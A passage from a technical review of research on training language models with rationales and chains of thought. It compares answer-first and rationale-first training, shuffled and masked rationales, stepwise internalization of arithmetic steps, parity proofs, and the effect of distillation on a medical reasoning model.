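Average scores rose from 86.29 to 87.52 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 86.09 to 87.23 for the Qwen of the same size. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen gained 0.55 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama gained the most, 4.23 points.

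COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, accounts for 2.4 of the 4.2 points in that largest gain. The model's score on it rose from 72.2 to 89.2. The rationales weren't needed for that improvement, because a control model whose second head predicted only the question and the label scored 91.4 on COPA.

Comparing the full method with this control gives a better estimate of what the rationales contributed. The difference is 1.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 3.1 for the smaller one, but these figures depend heavily on CB, a task that asks whether one text supports another. On CB, the smaller model's accuracy was 87.2% with rationales, 79.2% in the control and 88.8% under ordinary label-only training. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

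When rationales were paired with the wrong examples, the two Llama models' averages fell to 82.54 and 65.06, well below label-only training. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, and text that doesn't match the question can hurt performance considerably.

### When the model also reasons at test time

The losses that Zhu and colleagues found on 11 of 18 tasks aren't comparable to these results, because their rationale-trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

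For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 20,000 examples with rationales from GPT-3.5, using only rationales that led to the correct answer, so the losses don't come simply from teaching the model wrong answers. The losses disappeared when they replaced the rationales with blank sequences of the same length, which suggests that the content caused the losses rather than the extra tokens. This test can't show whether the content was harmful during training or when the model wrote it at test time.

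Rationales helped more on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in accuracy to the accuracy of label-only training, and it predicts no change when label-only accuracy is about 84%. (The printed slope is positive, which would predict gains on every task, so it must be negative to match their finding.) Under direct answering, Align's gains were also smallest for the models and tasks that already did well with labels alone. The two patterns may have different causes. Easy tasks leave little room for improvement in either case, but reasoning in writing can also lead a model from a correct answer to a wrong one.

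### The size of the effect

The table below gives the difference, in percentage points, between training with rationales and training on labels alone. The models answer directly in both cases. Where a cell lists several sizes or tasks, the differences are in the same order.

Separate-target training with a separately averaged label loss has the best record, but most of its gains are modest, and the largest come from small models or difficult tasks. Answer-first training gives conflicting results. Wadhwa and colleagues found that it helped, Shi and colleagues that it hurt performance at every size. The two studies differ in their tasks, languages and models.

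| Study | Model size | Task | Layout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 220M | e-SNLI, ANLI, CommonsenseQA, SVAMP | Separate-target | +1.1, +6.0, +1.1, +2.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 60M | The same four | Separate-target, original method | +0.5, +0.9, +0.1, +3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 60M | The same four | Separate-target with linked outputs | +0.3, +1.7, +0.7, +7.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 220M | The same four | Separate-target with linked outputs | +1.1, +7.6, +1.7, +5.4 |
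| Wadhwa and colleagues | 2B or less | Commonsense questions | Answer-first | Gain |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.5B, 1.8B, 7B, 32B | Five Chinese tasks, average | Answer-first (Explain) | −5.3, −5.1, −4.1, −1.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.5B, 1.8B, 7B, 32B | Five Chinese tasks, average | Separate-target, one average (Mix) | −2.9, −2.6, −1.5, −0.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.5B, 1.8B, 7B, 32B | Five Chinese tasks, average | Separate-target, two averages (Align) | +3.6, +2.9, +0.3, +0.4 |
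| Shi and colleagues | 0.5B, 1.8B, 7B | Four tasks left out of training, average | Separate-target, two averages (Align) | +8.1, +4.2, +1.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B, 4B, 8B (Llama), 8B (Qwen) | Seven English tasks, average | Separate-target, two heads | +4.2, +0.6, +1.2, +1.1 |

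## Must the explanation make sense, and does its position matter?

Wadhwa and colleagues also trained students on shuffled, masked and shortened rationales to find out what produced the gains they reported from answer-first training. Their students were the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all small even in 2024. The multiple-choice questions came from CommonsenseQA (five choices per question), OpenBookQA (elementary science, four choices) and QuaRel (two choices), the source of the question about the baseball pitcher. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote rationales averaging about 36 tokens.

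### Before or after the answer

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show students trained on the same rationales with the words reordered.

| Student | Dataset | Labels only | Rationale before answer | Rationale after answer | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CommonsenseQA | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 34.56 | 69.56 |
| GPT-2 | OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 41.64 | 70.15 |
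| GPT-2 | QuaRel | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 32.88 | 70.56 |
| Phi-1.5 | CommonsenseQA | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 19.37 | 72.19 |
| Phi-1.5 | OpenBookQA | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 38.81 | 69.51 |
| Phi-1.5 | QuaRel | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 45.28 | 81.01 |
| Gemma-2B | CommonsenseQA | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 25.80 | 71.13 |
| Gemma-2B | OpenBookQA | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 35.17 | 67.28 |
| Gemma-2B | QuaRel | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 20.52 | 76.50 |

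Answer-first training scored on average 8.3 points above label-only training and 3.3 points above rationale-first training. Some of the differences are tiny. GPT-2's advantage of 0.55 points on OpenBookQA amounts to about three questions in a test set of 500. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, but answer-first training gave the best score in all nine comparisons.

The two orders differ less than their names suggest. The example rationales in the teacher's prompt all begin with a phrase like "The answer is B because", so a rationale-first student names its choice, gives the reason, and then repeats the letter as its final answer. Unless the second letter differs from the first, bad reasoning can't have led the student to the wrong choice, though that is the usual explanation for why rationale-first students do poorly. The comparison is therefore poor evidence on whether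 small models benefit from reasoning before choosing an answer.

Other results on position conflict, so putting the rationale after the answer doesn't guarantee that the training helps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found the same advantage for answer-first training at about the same time, but on Chinese language-understanding tasks it did worse than label-only training at every model size. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) cites two 2025 studies of vision tasks in which answer-first training also did worse than training without reasoning.

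### Shuffling the words

Shuffling the rationale lowered GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA only from 70.92 to 69.56 when the rationale came after the answer, but from 67.20 to 34.56 when it came before.

When the rationale came after the answer, jumbling its words lowered all nine scores, by 1.2 points on average. Word order may therefore have helped a little, but students trained on jumbled rationales kept about 86% of the average gain over label-only training.

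When the rationale came before the answer, scores probably collapsed more because of the test than because of what the students had learned. These students had to write a jumble of words before giving their final answer. On QuaRel, where guessing would score 50%, they scored between 21% and 45%, so many of their outputs may have contained no usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues do not report how these students scored when answering directly, which might have shown that they had learned something from the jumbled text.

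Order also matters for newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) deleted more and more steps from the reasoning in the training examples, and accuracy fell steadily until it was no better than before training. Shuffling the steps left each one valid but made the overall solutions incoherent.

The coherence of the training text hardly affected how well the answer-first students answered. This supports the concern in *SCOTT* about rationales written after the answer.

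### Which words are enough?

Wadhwa and colleagues next replaced a random share of each rationale's words with a mask marker. With up to about 20% masked, students performed nearly as well as before, whether the rationale came before or after the label. From about 40%, the rationale-first students declined quickly, and at 60% they did worse than students trained only on labels. At high masking rates, they often wrote mask markers until they reached the output limit of 256 tokens.

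Answer-first students still gained something until more than 60% of the words were masked, after which they only matched label-only training. A masked rationale is as long as the original, so this is also a control for length. A long run of markers after the answer neither helped nor hurt. (The markers are easy to predict, however, so they may change the weights less than irrelevant words would.)

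Students didn't need rationales written in whole sentences. Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how strongly each rationale token influenced the answer of a GPT-2 student trained with the rationale before the answer, and kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens. For the pitcher question, these were the letter B and the words "because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". They then trained new students with the kept tokens placed after the answer.

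They also tried two other ways of choosing words. In one, crowdworkers picked up to 15 words from each rationale for about 2,000 QuaRel questions. The other used the 15 words closest to the correct answer according to Word2Vec, an older method that gives similar representations to words that appear in similar contexts. The table averages the three students' accuracy.

| Text after the answer | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
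|---|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Full rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Words chosen by people | not tested | not tested | 73.4 |
| Words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

The key tokens did at least as well as full rationales, even when shuffled. The Word2Vec lists were about as long but gave almost no benefit. This is the most useful control in the paper, because it shows that the gain doesn't come just from adding 15 related words to each example. Words related to "bodybuilder" may have nothing to do with throwing a baseball, whereas a key token like "strength" links the answer to the question.

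The words that people chose gave about half the benefit of the full rationale. Of these words, 73% were also key tokens, but they included only 59% of all the key tokens. People may have left out words that seemed unnecessary to a reader but were useful in training. Wadhwa and colleagues caution that people might have chosen different words in a different annotation task.

Finally, they trained GPT-2 to write meaningless filler tokens before its answer. Accuracy improved up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell, and it never matched the accuracy of students trained with rationales. The students trained on filler also wrote it at test time, which gave them extra steps of computation before the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. Filler doesn't always help, since the blank sequences that Zhu and colleagues used only matched label-only training.

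### What a model can learn from jumbled words

Suppose a rationale consists of 15 different words in random order. A model that could tell from the question and answer which words would appear, but not their order, would have an average loss of ln(15!)/15, or about 1.9 per word. A model that treated all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary as equally likely would have a loss of 10.8. A student can therefore remove most of its loss by learning which words go with which question. For the pitcher question, it has to connect throwing a baseball with strength.

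Much of the gain in these tasks seems to come from learning such connections rather than an argument. The repeated answer letter probably doesn't cause the gain, because a student that writes its answer first can copy the letter from that answer.

The connections may still amount to a reason, since even in a jumbled sentence the word "strength" would favor the strength rule over its rivals. The shuffling experiment shows that students didn't need the grammar of an explanation, but they may have needed its content.

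The rationales were short and the arguments simple, which also matters. Most questions depend on a single everyday fact that a pretrained model may already have learned, so a few words could be enough to make it more prominent. Other explanations depend on order. "Anna owes Ben because Ben lent her money" and "Ben owes Anna because Anna lent him money" have nearly the same words but opposite conclusions. A shuffled solution to Jesse's carpet problem would still contain 11, 15, 165 and 16, but it would no longer show which numbers to multiply. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test problems like these.

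### When the answer becomes visible inside the network

GPT-2's largest version processes each token through 48 layers. Wadhwa and colleagues used Tuned Lens, a tool that converts the internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next token, to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. They examined questions that the label-only, rationale-first and answer-first students had all answered correctly.

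In 80% of these cases, the answer-first student gave the correct answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The rationale-first student reached that level at layer 39 and the label-only student at layer 44. On a question about what powers an electric car's motor, the corresponding layers were 27, 33 and 40.

Training on rationales therefore changed the computation before the answer. A training-only effect requires such a change, but the result doesn't show what the students learned. They might have connected the question to the relevant fact sooner, or just become more confident. All three students got these questions right, so settling on the answer earlier made no difference to accuracy on them.

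A later study found a different pattern, so certainty in earlier layers is evidently not a general sign of training on explanations. For *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations, with and without explanations of the ratings. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The model trained with explanations had higher entropy in layers 26 to 31 and usually slightly lower entropy in the final layer, the 32nd. Shah and colleagues interpret this as more thorough deliberation, but entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are.

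### Random words and larger models

Shah and colleagues trained the model to rate how natural, comprehensive and relevant a conversation was. Explanations lowered the test loss on the ratings for all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. In another experiment on naturalness, the researchers replaced the explanations with random words.

Mean squared error, averaged over seven test sets, was about 0.018 without explanations, 0.017 with random words from a dictionary, 0.015 with random words from the dataset's explanations, and 0.012 with real explanations. Random words from explanations gave a little under half of the benefit of real explanations. Part of the improvement may be regularization, since the models trained only on ratings often began to overfit after one pass through the data.

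This seems to conflict with the result for shuffled rationales, but the controls differ. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words within each rationale, while Shah and colleagues drew words from the whole dataset, so a list might contain nothing about the conversation it was paired with. Real explanations may have done better than these lists because their words were relevant, and the experiment doesn't show how much word order added.

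Two other results suggest that a few relevant words provide much of the benefit. Explanations cut to 25 to 50 words worked about as well as full ones, perhaps because explanations usually began with an overall judgement. Explanations of the rater's confidence also worked about as well as explanations of the rating itself, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the two share much of their vocabulary. The paper doesn't state outright whether the rating came before the explanation, so it is less certain that these results measure direct answering.

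Irrelevant explanations didn't help the reinforcement-learning agents, and they harmed the two Llama models that Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained on mismatched rationales. A fluent rationale for a different question might harm a model more than a list of random words, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

Earlier results on extracting relations from text also conflict. *ExpBERT* (2020) used explanations to build a classifier's input features. On a task of finding married couples, the classifier scored 52.9 without explanations, 56.4 with random words in their place and 63.5 with real ones. On a task about diseases, random words didn't help. But in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023), randomly perturbed text did as well as annotated explanations, and one version did slightly better. Both methods also used the explanations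 at test time, so neither study measures the effect of using them only in training.

### Training only on the justification

Sin and colleagues tested a more extreme form of answer-first training on ten models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Their loss leaves out the answer y and counts only the tokens c₁, c₂ and so on of the justification that follows it:

L = − Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | x, y, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

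The model sees the correct answer during training but isn't directly trained to produce it, so any improvement in its answers must come from training on the justification. A long rationale also can't outweigh the label in the loss, because the loss doesn't include the label.

The training set had about 3,500 mathematics problems, and each model wrote its own justifications from the questions and correct answers. At test time, the models received an instruction to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Sin and colleagues report that trained models with this instruction beat untrained models without it in 91% of comparisons. But the instruction alone helped untrained models in 83% of comparisons, so the 91% figure doesn't isolate the effect of training.

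With the same instruction before and after training, the average gain was 1.0 point on six mathematics tests and 1.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, one average rose and the other fell, each by about 0.1 points. Training on justifications can affect the direct answers of fairly large models, but the effect here is small. The study didn't train any students on labels alone, so it doesn't show whether justifications are better training material than answers.

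The source of the justifications made a large difference to one model. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 40.2 on GPQA before training and 45.2 after training on its own justifications. It scored only 36.4 after training on a stronger model's justifications, and 38.4 when it first rewrote them in its own words. If only the quality of the argument mattered, the stronger model's justifications should have worked at least as well as Mistral-Small's own. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text that resembles its own.

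They also argue that the gains are not a byproduct of extra tokens, but their main evidence comes from prompts. When they asked untrained models to follow the answer with a justification, a statement of confidence or a summary, the average GPQA scores were 35.9, 34.5 and 32.6, respectively. This shows that what a model is told to write after an answer can influence the answer. It doesn't show that training on summaries would work less well than training on justifications. Testing that would require training separate models on each.

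### Fluent explanations that are wrong

A teacher model's usual mistakes, such as a plausible sentence with a false claim or an error in one step, are unlike shuffled or random words. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) compared training on only correct rationales with training on a selection that included imperfect ones, always with the correct final answer. The mixed selection scored 0.8 points higher on StrategyQA and 1.3 higher on a test of reasoning about dates. Using the teacher's answers instead of the correct ones lowered scores by 3.9 points on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP and 4.0 on the date test. Wrong answers thus did more damage than mistakes in the rationales, although the selection method also favored more varied rationales. The result may not carry over to direct answering.

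*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) separates mistakes in the reasoning from mistakes in the answer more cleanly. It combines wrong reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with a right answer, and right reasoning with a wrong answer, and corrupts between 10% and 100% of the training examples. It also varies the type of error and whether the error affects the first or last equation. To measure the effect of corrupted reasoning that is present only in training, researchers could place it after the answer and compare the students' direct answers with those of a student trained only on labels.

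## Can reasoning be learned in training and left out at test time?

On questions that depend on one everyday fact, student models got most of the benefit of a rationale from a few relevant words in any order. Multiplication is different because each written step supplies a number that a later step needs. When a model trained on written steps learns to give the same answers without them, researchers say it has internalized the reasoning.

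### Deleting the steps a few at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) proposed stepwise internalization. A model first learns to write all the steps and then the answer. The researchers then delete the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples and continue training, so the model has to start partway through the calculation. They repeat this until only the question and the answer remain.

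Their example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. They write every number with the lowest digit first, so 48 becomes 84, 360 becomes 063 and the answer, 408, becomes 804.

| Tokens deleted | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

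If z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps and s is the number deleted so far, the loss is

L = −log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

With s = 0 this is rationale-first training, and with s = m it is label-only training. The last stage therefore uses the same kind of examples as the usual baseline, but the model starts it with weights already trained in earlier stages.

Each time another token is deleted, the model's loss jumps, even if it had fitted the previous examples perfectly. Deng and colleagues used two remedies. They reset the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) after each deletion, because its running averages reflect the old loss. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases to make the next stage less abrupt. On seven-digit multiplication, leaving out either remedy made accuracy fall to zero and stay there.

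The pace and order of deletion also mattered. They deleted eight tokens per epoch, or pass through the training data, so removing the roughly 246 tokens of steps for a nine-digit problem takes about 31 epochs. Training failed on seven-digit problems when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch, and it went much worse when they deleted from the end of the steps instead of the beginning. They suspect that the model can spread the computation for early steps across all the positions of the question, whereas late steps depend on earlier ones and have few positions available for their computation.

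### Results on multiplication and word problems

The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. The models in the second and third columns answer directly.

| Digits in each number | Label-only training | Stepwise internalization | Writes all the steps at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
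| 9 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

On nine-digit problems the training-only effect is 99 points, far larger than any gain from machine-written rationales on language tasks. The baseline probably did not fail for lack of examples, since there were 808,000 training problems of each size. All runs had the same limit of 200 epochs or 24 hours on one GPU.

The method is less dependable than the table suggests. Deng and colleagues show two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed. One eventually solved the task, and the other failed once all the steps were removed. On eleven-digit problems, the model could not internalize all the steps, but with some of them removed it got more than 70% of the answers right at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

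A model that answers directly can also do some calculation as it writes the answer. The product of two nine-digit numbers has up to 18 digits, and the model writes them one at a time from the lowest, so it can use the digits it has already written. A model can also learn the task without written steps. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems, using a method specific to arithmetic.

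GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, is closer to ordinary reasoning. Its steps are short, with a median of about 20 tokens.

| Model | Label-only training | Stepwise internalization | Writes all the steps at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 38 | 51 | 68 |

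The gains under direct answering range from 3 to 18 points. GPT-2 Small kept about 60% of the benefit of written reasoning when it answered without the steps, while Mistral kept 43% and Phi-3 only 7%. Size alone can't explain the differences, because Mistral is larger than Phi-3 and kept much more.

Deng and colleagues point out that Mistral's 51% was higher than the 44% GPT-4 scored when answering directly. But GPT-4 had only five worked examples in its prompt, while Mistral had trained on 378,000 problems.

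### Copying internal states or keeping only the answers

Deng and Shieber published an earlier method with other colleagues in 2023. A teacher model learned to write the steps, and a student learned to reproduce the teacher's hidden states (the numbers a network computes at each layer) instead of its words. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small reached 97% on four-digit multiplication with this method, but only 10% on five-digit problems and 20% on GSM8K, where stepwise internalization scored ten points higher. The earlier method put all the reasoning into the hidden states at one position, the end of the question, whereas stepwise internalization lets the model use every position.

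Another technique is System 2 distillation, named after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The model reasons in writing about unlabeled questions, and the developers keep the answers on which several attempts agree. They discard the reasoning before training the same model to give those answers directly.

Training on reasoning that is left out at test time has taught models to ignore biased or irrelevant text in a prompt, to gain the benefits of rephrasing a question without rephrasing it, and to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. It failed on mathematical word problems that call for a chain of thought. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi et al., 2026) likewise describes the results of such methods on more sophisticated reasoning problems as mixed.

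Because the developers discard the reasoning, System 2 distillation is label-only training on labels the model produces itself. It can remove the need to write out reasoning at test time, but it provides little evidence about the value of explanations as training text. It also probably wouldn't help with long multiplication, where GPT-2 Small learned nothing useful even from labels that were all correct.

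### Why answers alone can be hard to learn from

Theorists study internalization with a simpler problem called parity. Suppose a question consists of eight bits, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of the bits at four of the positions, but the learner doesn't know which four. The product is −1 if an odd number of those four bits are −1.

Let the relevant positions be 1, 3, 6 and 8, and let the bits there be −1, +1, −1 and −1. A chain of thought can multiply them in pairs:

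b₉ = b₁ · b₃ = −1

b₁₀ = b₆ · b₈ = +1

b₁₁ = b₉ · b₁₀ = −1

The last value is the answer. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and every wrong choice, even one with three correct positions, gives the right answer on exactly half of all possible questions. A learner that improves by small adjustments therefore gets no signal that it is close.

The labels do contain enough information to identify the relevant bits. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits from 30, and each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 34 examples would usually be enough for a learner that could check every choice. Training by gradients can't check them all. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, cite a proof that if the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the length of the question, such training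 can't do much better than guessing with any practical number of examples and updates.

Altabaa and colleagues showed that steps can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In parity, the steps help because they make the rule possible to find, and the number of examples isn't the main obstacle. The first step, b₉, depends on only two bits, so there are 28 pairs to consider. The correct pair always matches b₉, while any other pair matches it half the time, so the learner can find the right pair before it knows anything about the rest of the rule.

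### A proof that the steps can move into the layers

Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn parity by training with the steps and then compute it without them. Each layer takes a weighted average of the values at earlier positions and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the layer gives equal weight to b₁ and b₃ and none to the other positions, the average is 0 when they differ and +1 or −1 when they agree. In both cases φ returns their product, so the layer only has to learn which positions to weight.

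At first, each layer attends equally to all its available positions. Near zero, φ behaves like a square, and the square of an average contains the product of every pair of bits. Of these, only b₁ · b₃ always equals b₉, so the gradient singles out those two positions. With enough examples, one large update fixes the layer's attention on them.

Training on the eight-bit example has two stages. In the first, all the steps are visible and the first layer learns to compute b₉ and b₁₀. In the second, the researchers replace b₉ and b₁₀ in the input with zeros. The first layer still computes both values internally, and the second layer learns to multiply them. At test time the model receives the eight bits and three blanks and gives the answer in a single pass.

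Each stage removes one level of the calculation, and each level has half as many steps as the one before. For k relevant bits, this takes log₂ k stages and the same number of layers, while removing the steps one at a time would take k − 1 stages. With 1,024 relevant bits, that is 10 stages instead of 1,023. The number of examples per stage has to grow slightly faster than the square of the question's length.

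The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The number of relevant bits is a power of two and grows in proportion to the length of the question.
- Only the attention weights train. The function φ and the other parts of the network stay fixed.
- Preset gates let each layer write at only one level of the calculation, and a special mask lets a step draw only on lower levels.
- After every update, the procedure rounds the attention weights to whole numbers, which stops later stages from disturbing layers that have already learned their part.

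The network's designer must therefore know the structure of the calculation in advance, though not which bits matter. The proof also doesn't cover stepwise internalization exactly as Deng and colleagues used it. Their training sequences became shorter as steps were removed, but in the proof the blanks remain and give the network extra positions in which to compute.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a four-layer network that took 30 bits as input, 16 of them relevant. The loss jumped at the start of each new stage but soon fell, and the trained network got every validation question right. Each layer had learned to attend to only the two values it needed to combine. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reasoning lacks such a neat hierarchy, so developers would need another way to divide it into stages.

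Tsilivis and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer network, with the reasoning steps removed one at a time during training. One layer can be enough in principle because parity depends only on how many of the relevant bits are −1. A network could count those all at once instead of multiplying the bits in pairs.

### Shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs

A network that answers correctly without the steps may therefore be doing a different calculation from the one it learned to write. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with counters, which add each new number to a running total and keep only the remainder after division by n. If n is 5 and the inputs are 3, 4 and 2, the written steps are 3, 2 and 4. A network could compute these in order, or add the inputs to get 9 and take the remainder once.

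They trained four-layer transformers to do 15, 20 or 25 such steps. Shallow networks could internalize the task, even though four layers would be too few if each layer replaced one written step. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more consistently than deep ones. The task was hardest when n was prime.

As the researchers removed more steps to make the model internalize them, accuracy tended to fall on out-of-distribution sequences, whose inputs had an unusual total. They attribute this to shortcuts that generalize worse than the step-by-step calculation. These shortcuts can work perfectly on familiar questions, so accuracy there wouldn't reveal the problem.

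This is nearly the opposite of the hope that explanations help a model learn a more general rule. Written steps may lead a model to such a rule, but the model can lose part of what it learned when further training rewards only the answer. For developers who want direct answers, the relevant test is out-of-distribution accuracy after all the written steps have been removed.

Tsilivis and colleagues also found that a fixed mixture of examples with long and short chains of thought may be enough for learning, without a gradual schedule. This could avoid the repeated retraining that makes stepwise internalization compute-intensive.

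### Making a reasoning model answer at once

All these methods retrain the model as they remove the reasoning steps. Loss jumps after each deletion, which suggests that stopping a model from writing its reasoning without such retraining will often hurt its performance. Shi and colleagues' rationale-first models lost most of their improvement when they had to answer directly, although some robot policies kept their improvement when they skipped their reasoning.

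In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Training raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% when the model reasoned before answering, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when it wrote 64 solutions and the most common answer counted.

They then measured how strongly the model favored its eventual answer before it began to reason. They placed the words "The answer is (" directly after the question and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.75 to the option it later chose after reasoning. After distillation, this fell to 0.64.

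Jiang and colleagues repeated the measurement after each step of the written reasoning. The distilled model settled on its final answer later, after 1.69 steps on average instead of 1.35. The lowest probability the model gave that answer along the way also fell, from 0.69 to 0.49. The final answer seems to depend more on what the model writes than it did before. They conclude that the model isn't simply choosing an answer and then justifying it in writing.

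The measure is the probability that the model gives, before any reasoning, to the answer it eventually chooses, whether or not that answer is correct. The fall from 0.75 to 0.64 therefore doesn't show that its direct answers became less accurate. Suppose that, before reasoning, a model gives 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to a wrong one. If it ends up choosing the wrong option, it scores 0.6. If training then leads it to reason its way to the correct option without changing those initial probabilities, the score drops to 0.4 even though its direct answer is the same.

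The comparison is also between the same model before and after distillation, so it doesn't measure a training-only effect.

The study's main purpose was to check the model's reasoning itself, which got worse. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, checked each step for factual errors without seeing the rest of the solution. Among the steps it gave a verdict on, the share with errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

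The error rate also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, so questions it got wrong can't account for the whole increase. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge, but a clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after distillation (40.7%, compared with 27.4% before).

The answers seem to have improved mainly because the model chose better among options it was already considering. When a vote over the 64 solutions decided each answer, distillation turned 159 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 corrected cases, the right option had been the runner-up before distillation.

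If the student had learned the teacher's medical knowledge, its explanations should have become more accurate. Training on explanations can evidently improve a model's answers without teaching it to explain them correctly. But Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy, improved in both its answers and its reasoning steps, and the error rate in Qwen3-8B's steps did not rise on a set of school science questions.

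### Tasks on which the steps themselves fall short

Internalizing reasoning can only preserve what the written steps have taught the model. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis et al., 2025) explored the limits of what those steps teach, using small transformers trained from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included every basic fact, such as each entity's height, but included problems that combine facts for only 90% of the entities. The test problems covered the other 10%.

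One model learned to give only answers. Another learned to write the steps first and did so at test time as well. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the unfamiliar entities. (For sorting, each position in the list counts separately.)

| Task | Answers only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91 | 96 |
| Sort three | 18 | 92 |
| Sort four | 4 | 83 |
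| Follow a chain of two relations | 0 | 100 |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 |

Both models got everything right on familiar entities, so the steps made a difference only in generalization. The last task was an exception, because the model wrote correct steps 93% of the time for unfamiliar entities but almost never reached the correct answer. Each attribute value can belong to many entities, so the model has to find the one entity common to two long lists. Training on the steps didn't teach it to do this for new cases, and removing the steps afterwards couldn't either.

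The models trained with steps also wrote them at test time, so the large differences in the table combine the effects of training and of written reasoning. These effects may be partly separable, because early in training the models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting their steps. The answers and steps became consistent only later, so some of the ability to answer may develop before the model can rely on what it writes.

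*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) examines a different limit on models' ability to draw conclusions from facts learned in training. A model that has learned "dogs are a type of mammal" may fail to list dogs when asked what mammals include. It may also fail to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded, even if it has learned that mammals are. Models can usually make such inferences when the facts are in the prompt.

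The researchers taught new facts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two remedies. In the first, called augmentation, a model read the whole set of facts and wrote out statements that follow from them, which the developers added to the training data. The second trained the model to recall relevant facts in writing before it answered, first with a teacher's examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. To make the comparison fairer, the model trained on the augmented data also received reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning.

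On the facts used for this training, augmentation did best at pure reversals, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is probably because the added statements repeated the test questions. Thinking did better when the model could combine several facts to reach the answer.

They then tested a second body of facts, which the model had learned without augmentation or further training. On these facts, augmentation did not measurably improve on ordinary fine-tuning, but thinking helped about as much as before. Even with thinking, the model was still far worse at pure reversals than a model with the facts in its prompt.

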